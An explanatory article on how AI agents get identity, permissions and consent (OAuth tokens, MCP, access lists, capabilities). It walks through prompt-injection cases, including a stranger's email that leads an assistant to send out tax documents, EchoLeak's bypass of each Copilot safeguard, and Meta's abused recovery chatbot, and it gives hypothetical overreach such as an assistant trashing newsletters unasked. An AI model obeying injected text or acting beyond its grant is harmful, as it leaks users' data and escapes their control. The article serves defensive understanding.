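# Boundaries, Identity, Permissions and Consent in AI Agents, and How They Fail as Systems Change

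## What are the boundaries of a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, sending messages, running commands and filling in forms on websites. People and firms deploy agents to work on their behalf, often with the user's accounts and credentials. Whether an action was proper depends on whose authority the agent acted on, what the systems around it permitted, and what the user had agreed to. In ordinary software, a programmer settles most of this before the program runs, but an agent chooses its next action while running, partly from text it has just read, so these can change during a task.

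Computer security has dealt with authority and access since the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, and much of its vocabulary carries over. Agents have made the old problem pressing again. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts rank what AI security most needs. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, after a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of incident reports. (One of the authors co-founded a company that builds oversight tools for agents, a conflict of interest that the authors disclose.)

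### One request, from sentence to action

A language model by itself only produces text. It can list the steps of a task, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent carries out those steps itself.

Suppose Ruth has an assistant that can read, send and delete her email. She types, "Find the plumber's invoice and send it to my accountant." Her request goes first to the harness, the ordinary code around the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as everything that runs between one call to the model and the next: code that assembles the model's input, looks for tool calls in its output, runs them, shortens long histories, and reads and writes memory. Even with the same model, coding harnesses differed by up to 40 times in the amount of text they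 processed per solved task, according to measurements cited in the paper.

To handle Ruth's request, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few remembered facts, the conversation so far and her new sentence into one text. All of it has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at one time. Instructions and material to process are not separated within the window, and Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give this mixing as one reason permissions are harder to get right for agents than for older software.

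A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application Ruth uses is called the host in MCP. It contains a client, which exchanges messages with one server, and in this case the server connects to her mail provider. When the client requests a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it takes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

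The model processes the assembled text and outputs a structured line containing the name of the search tool and the input "plumber invoice". Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet. The harness recognises the line as a tool call, the client sends it to the server, and the server queries the mail provider. The matching messages return by the same route and are added to the context window. The harness then calls the model again, and this time the output names the sending tool, the accountant's address and the attachment. The harness may show Ruth a permission prompt, which asks her to approve this one action before it runs. If she approves, or if the harness has no such step, the email is sent.

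No single component in this chain has all the information. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the context it needs. This protects Ruth's privacy, but it also means the mail server receives an order to send a file to an address and cannot tell whether she asked for it. The host therefore has to check consent. The draft Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. The Model Context Protocol documentation on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't prescribe how to ask. Hosts using the same protocol can therefore differ in whether they ask before sending an email.

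A server can also ask the user a question during a call. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required a connection to stay open for this. Since July 2026, the server can reply with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In comments that MCP maintainers published with the release, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to confirm a query that would delete data. The answer still comes back through the host, and the server cannot verify that a person gave it.

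### Where the agent's information lives

Shah and Kathrotia sort an agent's information into four stores. The working context is the text currently in the model's input. Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the model's input. Persistent memory holds notes that outlast the run, such as the accountant's address. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the mailbox and, through it, other people's inboxes. The harness moves information among these stores, and between agents, in eight ways.

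| Transfer | What moves | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Environment to working context | The text of the plumber's message enters the window |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and memories to working context | A new session starts with the accountant's address already loaded |
| Compaction | Older turns to session history, with a summary left in the working context | After forty emails, one paragraph stands in for the start of the conversation |
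| Memory write | Working context or session history to persistent memory | The agent stores a note that invoices go to the accountant |
| Consolidation | Several memories into fewer | Three notes about the accountant become one |
| Action | Working context to environment | The email leaves |
| Rollback | A saved earlier state back into the stores | After a mistake, the harness restores the drafts and the conversation |
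| Delegation | A task and some information to a second agent | A sub-agent receives the receipts to sort |

Each transfer is a boundary between the agent and something else, or between two parts of the agent, where code or a person can check what crosses. Often nobody has built the check. Many agents load a file of written rules during context assembly. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84 to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness, so they held only if the model followed them.

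Some transfers fail because they let in content that nobody has checked. The plumber's email might contain a sentence addressed to the assistant, which the model then follows as if Ruth had written it (prompt injection). Other transfers lose part of the content when they rewrite it. For example, compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working, can drop Ruth's request not to delete anything until she confirms. A rollback can also restore too little, because rewinding the conversation does not unsend an email.

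A fault at one transfer can carry over to the next. Shah and Kathrotia describe a chain that begins when an agent reads a web page with an embedded instruction. The page is long enough to trigger compaction, which drops a user's constraint. Text from the page enters memory, and a later session retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. Researchers have measured parts of this chain, including the path from a web page through memory to an action, but no common benchmark yet covers all of it, so how often the full sequence occurs is unknown.

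Current approvals and the harness's audit records of each transfer have to stay out of all four stores, because an agent can alter its environment and its memory, and a rollback cuts the transcript short. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness keep these records in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

### Identity, permission, instruction and consent

When an agent acts, people easily confuse who made the request, what that party may do, what it asked for, and what it knowingly agreed to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines terms that cover about half of these distinctions. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorizing means granting access to a principal, the party that holds the authorization and is accountable for its use. A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading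 or writing. For an agent, permission means what a system will technically let it do.

Their glossary doesn't define instruction or consent, and agents need both. An instruction is what the user asked for. Consent is what a person knowingly agreed to, and it may be narrower than the permission.

A permission can allow more than the user consented to. Google, for example, divides access to Gmail into scopes. One covers viewing messages and settings, another covers managing drafts and sending, and a third covers reading, composing and sending. The broadest scope adds the power to delete messages permanently, bypassing the trash. Suppose Ruth wants an assistant that writes drafts for her to check. The scope for drafts includes sending, so when she accepts it, the assistant also gets permission to send, although she consented only to drafts.

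An agent can also have permission to do something the user did not ask it to do. Suppose Ruth asks her email assistant which newsletters she has not opened this year. The assistant lists them and then moves three hundred to the trash. Its access allowed this, but she had only asked a question. An action outside the task the user gave is overreach, even if the system technically permitted it.

An agent can also be given an instruction without the permission to carry it out. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to immediately and permanently delete an old message containing a scan of her passport, but the assistant's scope doesn't include permanent deletion, so the provider refuses. Although Ruth owns the message and her instruction is clear, the assistant still lacks permission and should tell her so. If it looked for another way in, such as a browser where she is logged in, it would be treating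 her instruction as a permission she never gave.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that users quickly notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses access, but may not notice in normal use when it wrongly allows access. They concluded that there should be no access by default and that each permission should need a reason. Ruth will complain the same day about the message she could not erase, but she may not miss the newsletters for months.

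A user who asks an assistant to "tidy up my inbox" may never have considered that tidying could include deleting emails, though the assistant may have permission to delete them. No developer can settle such questions once for all users. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that blocks passport details from being sent to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a user who books through a specialist travel service and too permissive for one who never wants those details shared.

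### Lists, tickets and tokens

Permission systems are much older than AI agents. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes permissions with a table called the access matrix, which has a row for each domain and a column for each object that needs protection. A domain is a context with its own permissions, such as a user's account or a running program. The entry A(d, x) lists what domain d may do to object x. Most entries are empty, so systems store only the filled ones, usually in one of two ways that have different consequences.

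An access control list stores the table by column, so each object carries a list of who may use it and how. Ruth's mailbox might list Ruth with full powers and the assistant with permission to read and send. Lampson treated the idea as a generalisation of the scheme in CTSS, an early time-sharing system, which identified users by the name they gave at login. The system checks the list at every access, so removing a name ends that party's future access. But if the assistant logs in as Ruth, one entry covers both of them, and the system cannot distinguish her deletions from the assistant's.

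A capability system stores the table of permissions by row. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and its permitted uses, and anyone who presents it gets that access. Engineers first built part of such a system on a PDP-1 at M.I.T. Checking a capability is fast and simple, but revoking one is hard. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, describes a case in which Doe gives Smith a capability for a file and then remembers that the file holds confidential material. Doe cannot disable Smith's copy. Smith may also have passed copies to others without Doe's knowledge, and Doe would have to search the entire system to find them all. One remedy is to issue capabilities that reach the file only through an intermediate object, which the owner can destroy to revoke access.

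Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and compared it with the military's "need-to-know" rule. Least privilege also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused a given permission. Google's *Restricted scope verification* policy still applies the rule, so an app that only sends an occasional email for its user should not request full access to that user's mail. The rule is easy to apply to a program with one function. It is harder to apply to Ruth's assistant, because nobody knows when she sets it up what she will ask it to do. She must either grant enough access for every likely task, which is more than any one task needs, or grant access piece by piece and answer a prompt each time.

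An access token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits on scope and time. Most services follow the design in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). Before this design, people gave outside applications their passwords. Each application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and could reach everything in the account for as long as the password worked. The owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

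To get a token, the assistant sends Ruth to her mail provider's login page, where she proves her identity and approves a scope. The provider gives the assistant a short code, which the assistant exchanges for a token that it presents with each request to the mailbox. The assistant never receives her password. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires, so access can last for years even if each access token lasts only an hour. The token carries a scope and a lifetime but not Ruth's sentence about the plumber, so the provider will also accept it for a message she never asked for.

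Ruth's approval is an act of delegation, which means passing part of one's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another. The assistant may delegate in turn by handing the receipts to a sub-agent. Shah and Kathrotia point out that fixed code can check, without calling a model, whether the sub-agent's capabilities are a subset of those the first agent holds. This check cannot establish whether Ruth would have agreed to a second agent.

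### What changes after the permission

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the name "dynamics of use" to the way people establish and change the record of who may access what, and thought it at least as important as getting the record right at the start. They had changes to the record in mind. With an agent, the record can stay exactly as it was while nearly everything it referred to changes:

- The text in view grows with every email the agent opens, and much of it comes from people who hold no authority over the mailbox.
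- A summary replaces the conversation in which Ruth explained what she wanted.
- Notes from one task stay in memory and load again during another.
- A server adds a tool, or changes what an existing one does. Under MCP, a server that supports the feature should notify the client when its list of tools changes, but a notice to the client is not a question to Ruth.
- The developer replaces the model with a newer one, which may read the same instructions differently. The token still works.
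- Ruth granted access in March to deal with invoices, and by June she is using the assistant to plan a holiday.
- A colleague starts using the assistant while Ruth is on leave, or the thread it is answering gains three new recipients.

Different companies may make these changes, possibly without any contact with Ruth. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026. It describes how a deployed agent may combine a base model, an orchestration framework, plugins, a user's stored memory and sub-agents, supplied by various contributors. It lists as research problems how the duty of oversight should change when someone updates such an agent, reconfigures it or connects it to new tools, and who has the authority to suspend an approval.

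Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked, and they were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A token is a remembered result. The provider checks it at every request, but against the scope Ruth approved in March. Withdrawing the token can also cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder described an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, and cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. Similarly, if Ruth withdraws the assistant's access while it is refiling a thousand messages, she is left with a half-sorted mailbox, but if she waits for it to finish, it keeps reading mail she no longer wants it to see.

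## Why can text from outside direct an agent's actions?

In prompt injection, an AI assistant treats text from an outside source as an instruction. If this leads Ruth's assistant to send an email, her mail provider cannot tell that she did not ask for it, because the request looks exactly like one made on her instructions. A stranger can cause this without a password or access to the assistant, needing only a way to put text where the assistant will read it.

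### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The developer's rules, Ruth's request and the plumber's email all enter as tokens in the same sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter wants the whole CV assessed, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction.

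The harness puts a marker before each part of the sequence to show whether it came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. Developers train models to give the developer's text priority over the user's, and the user's over anything a tool returns. This priority is only a tendency the model has learned, and no mechanism stops a sentence in an email from influencing the next action as strongly as Ruth's request does.

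Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far models rely on the markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Since the wording never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The way the messages were written outweighed their new label. Across four models, the probe gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

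The probe's readings also correlated with what agents did. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages containing a hidden command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways. In 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe for resemblance to user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

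Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial models. The researchers conclude that today's models resist injection mostly by recognising attacks that resemble ones from training, and seldom by recognising where a text came from. If so, better resistance has a drawback, because a model trained to be suspicious of every request to upload a file will also be suspicious of Ruth's.

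### Why databases could be repaired

Databases had a similar weakness. Many websites used to build commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, by pasting a visitor's input into a half-written command. A visitor who typed the right punctuation into a name field could end the command early and add another, which the database then ran. Security engineers call this SQL injection and have known about it for nearly 30 years.

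The fix for SQL injection depends on SQL's fixed grammar. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's input separately, as a value for that slot. The input can't change the command's structure, whatever characters it contains. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

A harness can hand over the plumber's email in a separate slot too, but the separation is lost once the email becomes part of the model's input. Forbidding the model to act on anything an email asks for would also block requests the user wants it to follow. If Ruth tells her assistant to do whatever the plumber needs to book the visit, she wants it to act on the plumber's request for a photo of the boiler. In another task, the assistant should only report the same request to her. The right response depends on what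 Ruth meant, which no grammar can determine.

Developers can partly address the problem by marking outside text more conspicuously, training models harder on which instructions take priority, or screening incoming text for attacks. David C expects the first two to lower the risk but is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. He also thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, though this is a judgement based on how current models work, and nobody has proved it. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

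### The confused deputy

An injected sentence does harm through the authority the agent already holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the same fault in an ordinary program. About eleven years earlier, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and engineers had let it write to its own directory so it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

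The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

Ruth's email assistant can go wrong in the same way:

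1. Ruth approves a scope that covers reading and sending, and the assistant receives a token.
2. A stranger sends her an email with a passage asking the assistant to forward her tax documents. The stranger's only power over the mailbox is to put a message in it.
3. Ruth asks for a summary of the day's mail. The harness fetches the messages, and the stranger's passage enters the context window along with her request.
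4. The model outputs a search for the tax documents, and then a call to the sending tool with the stranger's address.
5. The harness passes the calls on with Ruth's token. The provider finds the token valid and the scope sufficient, and sends the documents.

The provider's check worked as designed. Ruth supplied the authority and the stranger supplied the purpose, and no component compared the two.

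Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and permit its use. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. Similarly, Ruth's request would come with permission to send one message to her accountant. A stranger could still get an address into the model's output, but the assistant would have no permission to send anything to it.

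This works for the plumber's invoice, where Ruth names the recipient, but much less well for "answer whatever needs answering", because she cannot list the recipients beforehand. It also does not stop the model from sending her accountant the wrong file. Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so an engineer could attach the right authority to each, but a language model produces every action by the same process, using everything in its context window. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do when confused.

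### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, the assistant searches their mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract that material by sending the employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of the vulnerability.

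The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a related question. Copilot's search then brought the email into the context window together with internal documents. The email's text directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in the web address of an image in the answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it tried to load the image without the employee clicking on anything, and the request sent the information to the attacker.

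Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each one. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers got their email through by wording it as though it addressed the employee. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch a page from elsewhere on request.

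The attack misused Copilot's authority to read whatever the employee could read. Nothing checked whether text from outside the organisation could cause internal data to leave it. Ravia calls this a "scope violation" and compares it to a low-privilege program getting a more privileged one to open files for it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot couldn't send emails by itself. Someone reviewing its list of tools might well have called it read-only, but it could send data out by displaying an image.

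The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and said that nobody had exploited it. EchoLeak still shows what an attack on a widely used product could do. Ravia believed that customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented it. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft later offered options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, though Copilot's answers may then leave out something relevant.

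The repairs did not end such flaws in the product. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists another vulnerability, with a severity of 7.1, that could let injected commands disclose information. This one required some action by the user. Microsoft has fixed it too, and the listing records no exploitation.

### The Instagram takeovers

Attackers exploited an AI assistant that Meta had built to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. In late May 2026, instructions for abusing it spread on Telegram, and attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released by the hackers, in which someone asks the assistant to link another person's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to reset the password.

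Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. The system did not verify that the email address in a request belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists the breach as occurring on 17 April and being discovered on 31 May, with 20,225 people affected. Meta told Nebraska that its figure for the state was an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the logins.

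The attackers misused Meta's power to restore access to any account, and they succeeded because the system didn't compare two email addresses. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case hardly counted as one, since the attackers simply asked the chatbot for access and hid nothing in a document. He blamed Meta for letting a chatbot carry out an entire account recovery. His criticism fits with Meta's explanation that there was a bug in the code behind the chatbot, because such a bug matters more when the chatbot can complete the process alone.

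The Instagram case is a confused deputy without an injected document, and it was much easier to repair than EchoLeak. Deterministic code can compare the address in a request with the address on file and refuse a mismatch, however persuasive the conversation. Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and said it would correct the check before relaunching it. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that used it, and the hackers said their method failed against those accounts.

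### Measured resistance

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare coding agents in July 2026, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters hostile text while working, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs tested each company's agent with and without an automatic reviewer that checks actions before they run.

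| Model | Automatic review of actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Yes (auto mode) | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes (Auto-review) | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No (full access) | 19.03% |

The differences are large, and Anthropic had most of its advantage even without the reviewer. Several features of the test limit what these differences show. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the table. It gave every agent the same basic browser tools and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published.

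Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. They were not, because each scenario ran ten times, so the uncertainty about new kinds of attack is larger.

Newer models probably resist prompt injection better than older ones. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to it than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's results, reports that attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single try, against about 18% for Opus 4.6, in a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

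Robustness has not improved steadily from one version to the next. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's score for robustness to known attacks on connected services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Agents take in most of their material through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 failed more often when attacks arrived this way than when testers typed them into the chat, where it rarely failed.

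### What a low rate leaves open

An attacker can send many hostile messages, so the success rate of a single attempt can understate the risk. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

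If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attackers would have succeeded within 20 tries. The slower rise suggests that nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while attacks succeed quickly in others. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular deployment, which may consist mostly of the more vulnerable situations. Repetition does not always help the attacker, since the success rate against Mythos Preview in Gray Swan's test was still near zero after 100 tries.

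Attackers can also learn from their failures. Anthropic has tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach in response to what the model does. According to VentureBeat, the lowest attack success rate without safeguards was 5.9%, again for Mythos Preview. Adaptation may not fully explain why this is higher than the 0.1% in Gray Swan's test, because the two tests also differed in other ways. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's rate fell to 0.5%, and to zero across 129 test environments when the testers also turned off its extended reasoning.

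A real attacker has some disadvantages compared with these testers. Someone who emails Ruth usually cannot watch her assistant respond, and failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. But an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, practice in private, and send Ruth only the version that worked.

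The number of targets also matters. Suppose an attacker sends one message to each of 100,000 people whose assistants read their mail. About 19,000 attacks succeed at the 19.03% rate, and about 90 succeed at 0.09%. The lower rate makes the average recipient much safer, but 90 successes may still be a good return for the attacker, because sending another email costs almost nothing.

The harm from attacks that still succeed depends on what each agent can reach. EchoLeak exposed anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and internal files. The hackers in the Instagram case claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. An attack success rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, because the owner can undo a mistake, but unacceptable for one that can pay invoices.

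The measured improvement makes many low-stakes uses reasonable, but it does not justify giving an agent more authority than its owner could tolerate being misused. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker might get direct use of every tool the model can call, and not to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. The article also gives a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would protect Ruth from the stranger. It would also stop her assistant from forwarding the plumber's invoice to the accountant after reading the plumber's email, unless the harness had fixed the accountant's address beforehand.

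## On whose authority does an agent act?

A service can check only what comes with an agent's request. When the stranger's email led Ruth's assistant to send out her tax documents, the mail provider saw a valid token with a sufficient scope. The way an agent reaches the account determines how much the service can find out about who is behind a request. The agent may use Ruth's own login, its own account, or a token that names both of them.

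### Three ways into an account

An agent uses Ruth's own login when she types her password into a browser that the agent controls, or lets it work in a browser where she is already logged in. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, calls this kind of access impersonation. The agent has the user's rights within some context, and the service cannot tell the agent from the user. Impersonation can be limited, for example with a token that names only Ruth though it expires in an hour, but a browser session usually lets the agent do everything Ruth can do on the site. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI's browser agent Operator for keeping users' logins as browser cookies, which made it harder for users to withdraw access, limit it, or check afterwards what the agent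 had done.

An agent can also have its own account, as a new employee would. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a proposal with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, describes one way to do this. The company that hosts the agents gives each one an identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a statement naming that agent. Once a service has chosen to trust the company, it will issue a token even to an agent it has never seen, and the service's policy determines what the agent may do. This suits a task that nobody in particular requested, such as a nightly stock check. It suits a shared office assistant less well, because every request reaches the service from the same account, whoever gave the instruction. A trainee who isn't allowed to read the payroll could get it through the assistant, whose account has access, and the assistant would become a confused deputy.

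In the third arrangement, which Jones and colleagues call delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. The token contains both names.

| Arrangement | What the service can tell | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own login | The request came through Ruth's account | Whether Ruth or a program made it |
| The agent's own account | Which agent made the request | Who asked the agent to make it |
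| A token for acting on Ruth's behalf | Which agent made the request, for whom, and within what scope and time | Whether Ruth wanted this particular action |

### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to enter the plumber's invoice in her online bookkeeping service. One authorization server, the system that checks logins and issues tokens, covers both her mail and her bookkeeping. The assistant needs a token for the bookkeeping service, and it can get one by token exchange:

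1. Ruth logs in at the authorization server and approves the access. The server gives the assistant a signed token about Ruth, which may include a field naming the assistant as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The assistant sends this token back as the "subject token", which shows on whose behalf it is asking. It adds an "actor token", which shows its own identity, and specifies the service and the scope it wants.
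3. The server authenticates the assistant, validates both tokens, and can check that Ruth's token names this assistant. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server skips the authentication, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.
4. The server applies its own policy. It either refuses or issues a new token, and if it grants a different scope from the one requested, its reply has to include the scope it granted.
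5. The assistant presents the new token to the bookkeeping service.

The new token is usually a short signed record with labelled fields:

| Field | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The server that issued the token | Her authorization server |
| sub | The person on whose behalf the agent acts | Ruth |
| act | The party now acting | The assistant |
| aud | The service that should accept the token | The bookkeeping service |
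| scope | The operations it permits | Add invoices |
| exp | When it expires | One minute after issue |

The bookkeeping service uses the authorization server's public key to verify the signature. It then checks that the token names this service, has not expired, and has a scope that includes adding an invoice. Some tokens are strings that only the authorization server can interpret, so the service queries the server to find out what they permit.

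The same standard can also produce impersonation. If the assistant sends no actor token, the new token names only Ruth. Even if the assistant sends one, the server might not record it.

Requesting access to several services at once can also give an agent more rights than it needs. Jones and colleagues describe the requested rights as the Cartesian product of the scopes and the services, meaning every scope at every service. If the assistant asks for "read" and "write" at both the mail and the bookkeeping service, it requests four rights, though it may have needed only to read mail and write invoices.

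The harness should handle all these tokens without showing them to the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving a model access to credentials, because injected text could get the model to reveal them. It also advises against static API keys, the long-lived passwords that many programs use to reach a service. These keys don't identify their holder, and anyone who copies one can use it.

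### Letting a third party verify the delegation

Ruth signs nothing in a token exchange, so the bookkeeping service relies on the authorization server's statement that she approved. South and colleagues propose adding a token that the user signs. A service or another agent could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted.

Their design extends OpenID Connect, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, in which an identity provider confirms a user's identity to other sites. It uses three tokens. The identity provider signs the first, an ordinary ID token about Ruth. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. Ruth signs the third, the delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The delegation token also refers to the other two, for example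 by including a cryptographic hash of each, so a site can detect a mismatch if someone attaches Ruth's permission to a different agent.

South and colleagues give an example of how information about an agent's limitations could help a service. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. The patient's file includes a video with a specialist's spoken comments, but the agent can read only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without taking the comments into account. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

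Ruth's permission also has to be in a form that software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that she write it in plain language, for example, "The agent may use this project's folders, except those with financial records." A model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, and Ruth checks the list before it takes effect. The limits then hold even if an injected instruction deceives the agent. The translation is the weak point, because the model may make an error that Ruth misses in a long list.

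The proposal also has a legal purpose. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be liable for what a representative does if an outsider could reasonably believe that the representative had permission to do it. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would make outsiders less reliant on appearances. They cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its website chatbot had told a customer. A British Columbia tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's own systems and held the airline responsible. It is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to agents that act more independently.

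*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* is a position paper and reports no trial of the design. It acknowledges objections that the system may be too complex for small developers and may entrench large identity providers, but argues that even an imperfect version would improve security. The paper allows an AI company to register Ruth's agent automatically in the background. If software also signed the delegation token that way, the signature would no longer show that Ruth knew what she was granting.

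### Where existing standards stop

Tobin South, the first author of that proposal, also led a wider review for the OpenID Foundation, the industry body that maintains OpenID Connect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that existing standards work well for an agent that uses several tools within one trust domain, where a single authority vouches for all the users and software. An example is a company assistant that searches the customer database and updates a project plan. The company's login system issues the tokens, and its administrators decide what each one permits.

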